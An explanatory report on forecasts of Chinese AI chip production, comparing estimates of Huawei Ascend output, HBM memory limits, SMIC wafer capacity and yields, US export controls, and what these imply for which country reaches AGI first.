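# Forecasts of Chinese AI chip production and what they imply for who reaches AGI first

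## What is being forecast, and how is an AI chip made?

AI chips are processors designed for training and running AI models. Most of the world's supply comes from American designers, above all Nvidia, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China. Chinese companies therefore design their own, and the most important are the Ascend chips from Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company. Forecasts of Chinese AI chip production are estimates of how many of these chips China's industry can make in a year. Officials, banks and research firms produce them partly because they want to know whether a Chinese or an American developer will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work.

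Forecasters estimate the number of chips from factory capacity and memory supply, then multiply it by the speed of each chip to get total computing power, or "compute". Compute affects how soon a developer reaches AGI because developers use it to run experiments, train models and run the finished models.

Each step from chip output to compute to AGI adds uncertainty. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) collects estimates of Huawei's 2025 output that range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips, and suggests that the lowest may cover only chips made entirely within China. It also lists published speeds for a single model, the Ascend 910B, that range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. The step from compute to AGI is even more uncertain, because nobody has a tested formula for predicting when a given stock of chips would lead to AGI.

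There is at least good reason to think the link exists. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, cites two Chinese executives. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been the problem. Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the "most severe problem" in 2025. These remarks show that the shortage hurts Chinese AI companies, but not how many months it delays them.

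### From wafer to package

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. A factory prints circuits onto it layer by layer with light, a process called lithography, and then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces, or dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. How much it can do depends on its area, its design and how densely the factory packs the transistors. Density increases with each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node. Nodes have names such as 7 nm and 5 nm, with smaller numbers for newer nodes.

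The newest nodes rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. China's factories cannot buy EUV machines, so they use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times to print finer lines than one exposure could. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, notes that pushing this method further lowers throughput and raises costs and the risk of failure.

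Some dies come out broken, and the share that work is called the yield. Yield depends heavily on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered evenly at random, yield is roughly e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, a defect density that leaves 70% of 137 mm² phone chips working would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working.

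Huawei seems to have designed around this. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 2026 Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone example, the formula gives a yield of about 18% for the larger die and 35% for the smaller. A wafer also fits more of the smaller dies, so it would supply over three times as many good ones and about twice as much working silicon. These figures only illustrate the direction of the effect, because SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the dies, doesn't publish its real defect density, and designers can often rescue a flawed die by switching off the faulty part. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies.

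A logic die also needs a constant flow of data, and ordinary memory on a circuit board is too slow to keep up. Leading AI chips instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers produce by stacking dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The stacks sit beside the logic die on an interposer, a base layer with thousands of tiny copper connections that is usually made of silicon. Joining these parts is called packaging. Since a single logic die can't grow much beyond 850 mm², designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Bigger packages have more bonds that can fail, and a failed package can waste good dies and memory.

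Epoch AI assumes that a finished chip takes five months from the start of its memory wafer, so a production line that opens in September adds no chips to that year's total.

Every chip needs its full set of parts, so the scarcest one sets the output:

chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (working memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The 910C uses two logic dies and eight 16 GB stacks of memory, for a total of 128 GB. If Huawei had 2 million working dies and 4 million working stacks, it would have enough dies for a million chips but only enough memory for 500,000. If 80% of packages worked (Epoch AI's assumption for past production), Huawei would get 400,000 working chips. Doubling the supply of logic dies would not increase that number, because memory is the limit.

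A forecast based on logic factories alone can therefore be far too high. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, named HBM as the bottleneck, and Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion for 2026. However, the limit is less strict than the formula implies. Huawei sells one version of the 950, the 950PR, with memory that Epoch AI believes is closer to LPDDR, a slower kind that Chinese firms can make in quantity. This lets Huawei produce more chips, but those chips suit fewer jobs.

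### Who does what

Few companies do more than one of these steps at scale. The main ones line up as follows.

| Step | China | Nvidia's suppliers and Nvidia itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Huawei | Nvidia (United States) |
| Logic dies | SMIC | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT, and the smaller XMC | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |

In practice the two columns overlap. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei's output is therefore different from what China can make by itself, and a forecast for a year in which Huawei is using up foreign parts is a poor guide to the year after. Huawei's output also leaves out AI chips designed by other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which compete with Huawei for the same domestic memory.

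According to Allen, Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in mid-2019 on TSMC's 7 nm process, before Nvidia had a 7 nm AI chip on sale. In 2020 the first Trump administration tightened its restrictions on Huawei and cut the company off from TSMC, though the cutoff proved temporary. The same administration also blocked SMIC from getting an EUV machine that it had reportedly ordered in April 2018.

Those measures hit particular companies and one type of machine. The broader controls came later, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that regulates exports:

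- 7 October 2022, chips and tools. The rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. They also required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including logic chips with modern transistor designs at 16 or 14 nm and below. Factories under Chinese ownership faced a presumption of denial.
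- 17 October 2023, tightening. With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) came a new limit on "performance density", meant to stop designers from working around the old threshold. The update covered more types of chipmaking equipment, and it extended the chip controls to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
- 2 December 2024, memory. The package in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) added HBM, including some that foreign firms make outside the United States. It also covered 24 more types of manufacturing equipment, and some of its provisions allowed until 31 December 2024 for compliance.

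The first two rounds of export controls did not restrict HBM itself, so for more than two years Chinese designers could legally buy the memory for chips that they were barred from importing whole.

### Making, obtaining and using compute

The compute available to Chinese developers depends on more than how many chips China makes. Production is what a country's firms make in a year. Acquisition is what its firms obtain in a year from all sources, including imports and smuggling. Accessible compute is everything they can use at a given moment, including older chips and capacity rented abroad.

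Suppose a country's chip companies make 100 units of compute in a year. Its AI firms buy all of it, import another 50 units and smuggle in 10, so production is 100 units and acquisition is 160. The firms also have 140 units in service from earlier years and rent 60 in foreign data centres, which brings their accessible compute at the end of the year to 360. If production had been half as large, accessible compute would have been only 14% lower. With no older chips and no foreign suppliers, the same shortfall would have halved accessible compute.

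The published datasets measure different points along this path. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI tries to count chips that have reached customers, some of which may not yet be installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes separate estimates of the compute that developers use, rather than the compute they own. A system's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) maps large AI computing systems by country but notes that many of them are open to remote users through cloud services. In November 2026, the US government moved to restrict this remote access for Chinese companies with a rule summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

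### H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in speed that adding up units is close to meaningless. Analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, with Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, as the yardstick:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Epoch AI normally defines peak speed as the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, which is 1,979 trillion for an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly half an H100.

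The conversion can give odd results. The 910C does not natively support the 8-bit format that Epoch AI uses, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's and rates it at about 0.8 of an H100. By this measure the 910C, Huawei's 2025 chip, beats its 2026 successor, the 950, which Epoch AI nonetheless calls Huawei's most powerful. The 950 has much less logic silicon, but it can do 4-bit arithmetic at twice its 8-bit speed, which an 8-bit comparison does not measure.

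H100-equivalents also leave out memory speed. The 950PR and 950DT contain the same logic die, so they count for the same number of H100-equivalents, but the 950DT moves 4 terabytes of data per second and the 950PR moves 1.6. This difference matters a great deal when a model is writing its answer, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory. It matters little when the model is reading a prompt, which is mostly arithmetic.

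Counting H100-equivalents also leaves out networking. The total is the same whether the chips share a fast network or sit in separate buildings. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and they sit idle whenever data from other chips arrives late. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips in one fast network, compared with 72 in a current Nvidia rack.

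Software may be the largest factor that H100-equivalents leave out. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of words) per second per chip with one program for running models, and 9,228 with another. Huawei's programming tools are currently much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI judges that Ascend chips probably deliver less in practice than their H100-equivalents suggest.

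### What would count as reaching AGI first?

"Reaching AGI first" is also hard to measure, because it could refer to the first system running inside a laboratory, the first public announcement or the first wide deployment. A different developer could be first in each case. A company might keep its system secret for months while testing it or using it for further research, and a rival might announce a weaker system in the meantime.

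These events depend on chips in different ways. Building the first internal system takes compute for experiments and training. Wide deployment takes enough chips to serve millions of users at once, so a country short of chips could build a model as good as the world's best and still be slow to spread it through its economy. An announcement requires little more than a claim and a definition that suits it. Definitions vary. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom Allen quotes, speaks of systems with "all the cognitive capabilities humans have", which is a higher bar than matching skilled people at most cognitive work.

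Forecasts of who will reach AGI first often don't specify which event counts as reaching it. Someone who expects an American laboratory to have AGI in-house by spring, and a Chinese one to be first to release it to the public that autumn, could name either as first. Some forecasts also don't define what makes a developer Chinese, which matters because a company with headquarters in Hangzhou can train a model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

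## How many Ascend chips does Huawei make?

Huawei does not publish production figures. The best-supported estimates are about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and about 1.5 million in 2026. Published numbers vary widely. Much of the variation comes from people counting different things, but some of it is real disagreement.

The lowest estimate came from the US government. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House subcommittee that Ascend production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000", as Zafar reported in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis projected four times as many. Later that month Bloomberg described Huawei's internal plans for 2026 in a story that Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers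 in China* (2025).

Nvidia also gave the US government a report on Huawei's output in 2025, which The Wire China has reviewed. That December, Bloomberg reported a new and much higher official estimate, which the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) challenged in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Epoch AI published its own estimates in 2026. The newest count, by the market research firm IDC, covers shipments up to June 2026 (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, Reuters).

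| Date | Who | Quantity | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kessler (Zafar) | Ascend production capacity | 200,000 or fewer (2025) | Government assessment, no method given |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Ascend chips shipped | 507,000 (2024), 805,000 (2025, projected) | Model of die stocks, factory capacity and memory |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg (Gulf News) | Planned 910Cs, and planned dies for the whole line | 600,000 910Cs, up to 1.6 million dies (2026) | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
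| 2025 | Nvidia (The Wire China) | Huawei AI chips sold | 200,000–450,000 (2024), 1 million (2025, projected) | Compiled from think tanks, banks and SemiAnalysis |
| December 2025 | US officials (House Select Committee on China) | 910C production capacity | "a few million" (2026) | Unnamed source, no method given |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Ascend chips produced | 800,000 (2025), 1.5 million (2026, median) | For 2026, adds up the chips that each source of memory could support |
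| October 2026 | IDC (Baptista and Pan) | Huawei AI chips shipped in China | Over 300,000 (first half of 2025), 572,000 (first half of 2026) | Market tracking |

SemiAnalysis's and Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 nearly match, but Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Nvidia's report contained no original modelling, and Nvidia used it to argue that Washington should allow sales of Nvidia chips to China before Huawei took over the market.

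### Dies, packages and plans

Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million counts dies rather than chips. Huawei was planning about 700,000 chips, made up of 600,000 910Cs with two dies each (1.2 million dies) and 100,000 units of a new design with four (400,000 dies). Bloomberg's sources said the projection included dies already in inventory, so it doesn't measure a year's factory output.

The same article gives up to 1 million dies for 2025. Huawei had told customers that it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of that year, and it had set aside about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. Each 910C uses two dies, so those 300,000 chips would use 600,000. If the other 400,000 dies all went into the older 910B, which uses one, Huawei would have finished 700,000 chips in 2025, about 13% fewer than SemiAnalysis's 805,000.

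The estimates of total production can be brought fairly close together, but they still disagree on how many of the chips were 910Cs. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected 653,000 of the 2025 chips to be 910Cs, more than twice Bloomberg's number. Epoch AI is closer to SemiAnalysis, having assumed about 610,000 910Cs over late 2024 and 2025 when it calculated how much memory Huawei had used. Either Huawei made far more 910Cs than it had told customers to expect, or the analysts have overestimated the number. Bloomberg's sources said that output improved a good deal over the summer, which might explain part of the gap.

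### The dies from TSMC

In 2024, in breach of US export controls, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies, which can be used in both the 910B and the 910C.

Here too, people mix up dies and chips. The House Select Committee on China writes that TSMC produced nearly three million "chips" for a Huawei shell company, and Nvidia's report used similar language. Each 910C contains two dies, so 2.9 million dies would make at most 1.45 million 910Cs, and fewer once some packages fail.

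That is still a very large stock compared with what Huawei was shipping. SemiAnalysis's own figures make it possible to work out how many dies Huawei needed:

- In 2025, 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 910Bs would contain roughly 1.46 million dies.
- In 2024, 507,000 chips, most of them 910Bs, would contain somewhere between 510,000 and 760,000.
- If a fifth of packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have used between 2.5 and 2.8 million dies over the two years.

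The TSMC stock could in principle have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. It probably didn't, since SMIC was also making Ascend dies, but shipments of 800,000 chips in 2025 could still be consistent with almost any level of production at SMIC, including a very low one. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on chip policy, made a related point to The Wire China, asking why Huawei went to TSMC if it could have made that many chips itself.

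SemiAnalysis nonetheless expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would sit unused for lack of memory. The same article also says that Huawei's output would have been 1.175 million chips if memory had matched the supply of dies, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC stock to run out by about June 2026. After that, Huawei would depend on SMIC, and its shipments should be a better measure of domestic production.

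### Was Kessler's figure wrong?

Kessler's number was too low as a forecast of how many Ascends would reach customers. IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2025, so Huawei passed his full-year number at around the time he gave it. Huawei may have made some of those chips in 2024, but his number is still too low, because it is far below every other full-year estimate for the Ascend line.

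Kessler may instead have meant only chips made entirely within China, the reading that You and colleagues suggested. An official in charge of export controls cares most about what Huawei can make once it can no longer get chips from TSMC, and "capacity" would be a natural word for that. The TSMC stock would then account for the rest, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

Kessler's statement fits less well. Representative Bill Huizenga had asked him whether the 200,000 figure, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already used, covered Huawei's advanced chips or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler answered about Ascend chips and didn't mention where the dies came from. In the full sentence, quoted by Swarajya, he also projected that "most or all of that" would be delivered to companies within China, so he seems to have meant actual deliveries. And if SemiAnalysis is right about SMIC, 200,000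 was too low even for chips with only Chinese dies.

It is also possible that he was repeating a sales figure. His 200,000 exactly matches the number of 910Cs that Huawei had offered to outside customers for 2025, though that could be a coincidence. Such a count would leave out every 910B and all the chips that Huawei kept for itself.

Kessler's number was about four times too low for Ascend chips of all kinds, but may have been roughly right for a smaller category that he didn't name. Nobody outside the government can settle which he meant, because he gave no method. Later accounts left out even the limits he had stated. Nimitz Tech's (2025) summary of the hearing records his answer as a figure for China's chip production, and The Wire China treats it the same way. Kessler had warned the subcommittee not to take too much comfort from the number.

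Six months later, the official estimate was far higher. In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) attributed the decision to a belief that Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. It also reported that officials had concluded Huawei would be able to produce a few million 910Cs in 2026.

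This figure is very hard to believe as a forecast of finished chips. Two million 910Cs would take four million working dies, two and a half times as many as Huawei planned to have for its whole Ascend line. Epoch AI expects 430,000 910Cs in 2026. Even Nvidia, which had a strong incentive to play up Huawei's production, estimated that SMIC would have made only a little over 700,000 by the end of that year.

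The officials may have been counting logic dies without accounting for the supply of memory. SemiAnalysis had calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for every die that China's advanced factories could produce, but about 300,000 with Chinese memory alone. "A few million" would be a reasonable, even cautious, estimate if memory were not a limit. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, asked Lutnick to brief him on the evidence by 15 January 2026.

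Some large numbers in this debate are assumptions made for the sake of argument, not forecasts. Chris McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. He called these figures "very aggressive" and argued that Huawei would stay far behind Nvidia even at that output. His 2025 figure has since become the central estimate.

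### What makes up the 1.5 million

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 has four parts, each tied to a different supply of memory.

| Chip | Units | Source of memory | Foreign components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | None needed |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | Memory, and probably some TSMC dies |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | None needed |
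| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | Memory |

About 510,000 of the chips, a third of the total, therefore depend on foreign memory. The other 990,000 could use Chinese memory and Chinese dies, though SMIC makes those dies partly with foreign machines. Only 240,000 combine domestic production with high-bandwidth memory.

The 910C production in the table won't recur, because it relies on stockpiled memory. Epoch AI attributes 280,000 of those chips to what remained of the stockpile. The other 150,000 are possible because memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. The smuggling estimates are the least certain part of the model. Epoch AI infers them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and asks readers to treat the result as a scenario.

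The 950PR matters more to the total, and the evidence for it is also weak. Epoch AI counts all 750,000, but that number is a Huawei production target, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported without naming a source. If Huawei makes only 500,000, the total drops to 1.25 million. Epoch AI also notes that its median is close to a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but that figure also reflects what Huawei hoped to do.

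The 950PR is also the reason forecasts for 2026 roughly doubled within a year. Without it, Epoch AI's total would be 750,000, close to the 700,000 chips in Bloomberg's report and under SemiAnalysis's ceiling of 1 million for a year without new foreign HBM. SemiAnalysis had considered chips with slower memory but dismissed them as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models at large scale. The 950PR is such a chip, and Tom's Hardware describes it as the one China's largest technology companies most want to buy. Whether Huawei's output really doubled in 2026 depends a good deal on how useful one considers the 950PR.

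### Shipments, prices and orders in 2026

IDC's count makes 1.5 million shipments in 2026 look plausible. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half, so it would need a steep rise to about 930,000 in the second. Shipments seem to have risen similarly in 2025, with a little over 300,000 by June and roughly 800,000 by December. The same proportions would give Huawei about 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei also planned full-scale shipments of the 950PR for the second half and the 950DT for the fourth quarter, which makes a second-half increase more likely.

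Huawei could do little late in the year to increase that year's output. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar technology at TSMC. By that estimate, nearly every logic die in a chip that Huawei finishes in 2026 must have started production by the end of April.

Huawei's revenue fits these estimates less well. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders it already has. That is $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips, while Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. The 950PR is presumably much cheaper, and chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud may not count as sales. If these don't explain the gap, Huawei may be selling fewer chips than the estimates imply. The 2025 figures give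 a similar $9,400 per chip, so any problem probably affects both years.

Huawei could clearly sell more Ascend chips than it makes. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of the 950PR rose by about 20%. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek alone plans to put at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

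Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, claimed in late September 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report based on The Register. IDC found that Nvidia sold more there in the first half of the year, with 678,000 chips to Huawei's 572,000. Xu could be right about a later period or another measure of sales, but Huawei concedes that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is hard to establish.

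### The roadmap

In September 2025 Huawei published a three-year plan for its Ascend chips, which was unusual for a company that had kept such things secret. At its annual conference on 17 September 2026 it brought part of the plan forward. With the additions that Epoch AI lists, the schedule is now:

- 950PR: in mass production since the first quarter of 2026
- 950DT: fourth quarter of 2026
- 960DT: first quarter of 2027, moved up from late 2027
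- 960PR: third quarter of 2027
- 970: late 2028
- 980: 2029
- 990: 2030, the first Ascend to stack logic dies on top of each other

An earlier launch doesn't necessarily mean more chips. The 960DT is due only a quarter after the 950DT, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both on the same process, so the two will probably compete for wafers. Huawei says each generation has roughly twice the computing power of the last. Without a denser process, most of the 960's gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package, so each wafer would make fewer 960s than 950s. Huawei's unit count could therefore stall in 2027 even as its total computing power kept growing.

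*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the conference that supply cannot keep up. The Straits Times reports that Wang Tao, the chairman who presented the new dates, did not explain how Huawei would get past its manufacturing bottlenecks.

### Cambricon and the other Chinese chipmakers

According to IDC, Huawei accounted for 28% of all AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Those four shipped roughly 380,000 of the market's approximately 2 million chips, and Huawei accounted for only about 60% of the five companies' total.

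Cambricon had the most ambitious reported target. It aimed to deliver about 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its most advanced models, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. That would more than triple its 2025 output. The 5% share IDC gives Cambricon amounts to only about 100,000 chips by the end of June, so to reach the target it would need to ship four times as many in the second half as in the first.

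Cambricon's target also can't simply be added to Huawei's, because SMIC makes the dies for both and its capacity is scarce. Only about one in five of Cambricon's largest dies reportedly works, so each finished chip uses a lot of that capacity. According to a Wall Street Journal report that the House committee cites, the Chinese government was already rationing SMIC's capacity in November 2025 and putting Huawei's orders first.

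## How much can SMIC's advanced factories produce?

SMIC doesn't publish how many advanced wafers it starts each month, and estimates of its capacity differ by a factor of two or more. If the larger estimates are right, SMIC could make many more AI dies than Huawei has memory to use, while the smaller ones would mean that its advanced production lines are already nearly full.

### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

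A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, or mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. For its finest layers SMIC uses DUV machines whose light has a wavelength of 193 nm. One exposure can't print lines much closer together than about 76 nm from centre to centre, and a 7 nm-class chip has some lines 40 nm apart or less. (The "7 nm" in the name no longer measures any part of the chip.)

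SMIC makes up the difference with repeated exposures, a method called multi-patterning. In the simplest version, the factory splits a dense pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another version, it prints widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each and removes the original line, which leaves two thin lines in place of one, or four if the process is done twice.

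TSMC's first 7 nm process also used only DUV, so the technology is established. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Dutch company ASML's NXT:1980 DUV machine can make 7 nm-class logic and that export rules allowed it into China, even into some SMIC plants.

The drawback is that each extra exposure makes chips more expensive. It takes up machine time, so the factory gets fewer wafers from the same equipment. It also requires more coating, etching and cleaning, and the new pattern has to land within a few nanometres of the old one. If each extra step spoiled only 0.1% of dies, 100 extra steps would spoil about 10%. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) relayed doubts from a Taiwanese newspaper, Commercial Times, that SMIC's customers could match American AI chips on cost under these conditions.

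SemiAnalysis thinks DUV could probably go beyond 7 nm for anyone willing to accept or subsidise the low throughput and yield. According to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), the industry consensus is that mass production at 5 nm and beyond requires EUV. The two views are compatible, because a factory can make a chip long before it can make it cheaply in large numbers.

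SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend 910C takes eight months to make. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* divides this into about six months of wafer processing and two of packaging and assembly. The three months usually quoted for TSMC seem to cover only wafer processing. If so, SMIC takes about twice as long as TSMC at that stage, rather than the nearly three times suggested by comparing eight months with three.

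A long production cycle doesn't reduce monthly output by itself. A factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month eventually finishes about 10,000 a month, minus any it scraps, whether each wafer takes three months or six. But with a six-month cycle, the factory has 60,000 wafers in progress instead of 30,000, and its engineers wait twice as long to see the full effect of a process change. New capacity also takes longer to produce finished wafers, so a line that opened in the summer of 2026 counts towards 2027 output.

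### N+2, N+3 and N+4

SMIC has two 7 nm-class processes in use, N+2 and the newer N+3, and a third, N+4, on the way. In an article on Cambricon, TrendForce described N+2 as the most advanced Chinese process with the best stability and yield. N+3 is denser, at what Epoch AI estimates is 113 million transistors per square millimetre, and Huawei uses it for the Ascend 950. N+4 should reach about 137 million, roughly 20% more, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to move to it with the Ascend 970 in late 2028.

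TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million transistors into the same area, twice as many as N+3. Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay near two through 2030. SMIC will move to N+4 and then N+5, but TSMC plans to have a 1.6 nm-class process in production by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029.

SMIC trails in efficiency as well as density. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor found that N+3 had improved on density, but the chip still lagged well behind foreign rivals in efficiency (described in Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

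Low density also lowers yield, because the same design needs a larger die. A design with 90 billion transistors would fill about 400 mm² on TSMC's N3P and 800 mm² on SMIC's N+3. If TSMC got 50 working copies of this design from a wafer, SMIC would get about 8, even if its defect rate were as low as TSMC's.

### From wafers to working dies

A rough calculation shows how much die size matters to Huawei. For a wafer of radius r and a die of area A, a standard approximation is:

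dies per wafer = πr² ÷ A − 2πr ÷ √(2A)

The second term allows for the partial dies lost around the edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's 665 mm² dies, or 143 of the 950's 400 mm² dies.

In Epoch AI's phone example, 70% of 137 mm² dies work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The earlier yields of 18% and 35% for the two dies are based on this defect density.

The 70% is an assumption, and published estimates for SMIC are somewhat better. Morgan Stanley expected the yield on SMIC's AI dies to reach 30% by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The bank Mizuho estimated about 30%, according to Wccftech's *Huawei will likely sell over 700000 units of its Ascend 910*. If 30% applies to the 910C's die, the defect density is about 0.18 per square centimetre, and the 950's die would have a yield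 of 48%.

| | 910C die (665 mm²) | 950 die (400 mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield, from the phone example | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Yield, from the banks' 30% | 30% | 48% |
| Good dies per wafer | 24 | 69 |

At two dies per chip, a wafer supplies enough logic for 7 of the 910C or 25 of the 950 using the phone example, and 12 or about 35 using the banks' figure. Shrinking the dies therefore gives Huawei roughly three times as many chips per wafer, though each 950 contains only 60% as much logic silicon as a 910C. The gain would have mattered less while Huawei still had millions of TSMC dies in stock. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* similarly argues that small dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese designers in general workable yields and large volumes.

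The comparison assumes the same defect density for both chips, but SMIC makes the 950 on N+3 and presumably makes its 910C dies on N+2, which is more mature. Still, on the banks' figure, N+3 could have more than twice as many defects per square centimetre as N+2, and a wafer would still give Huawei more good 950 dies than 910C dies.

### How many wafers?

The best-known forecast is from SemiAnalysis, which expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafer starts a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis called these figures conservative.

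Nikkei's sources gave a much lower number in early 2026. Its report, published by KrASIA as *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, put China's current output of "relatively advanced" chips at less than 20,000 wafers. Two people said the country aimed to reach 100,000 in one to two years, and one of them said it aimed to add another 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reads these as monthly figures and treats the 500,000 as a total rather than an addition.

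The estimates may differ partly because they define "advanced" differently. Tom's Hardware separately reports that capacity at 22 nm and below was 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and could reach 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. Those ranges are close to SemiAnalysis's numbers but include older processes. If the ranges are right, 7 nm capacity must be lower than SemiAnalysis estimates.

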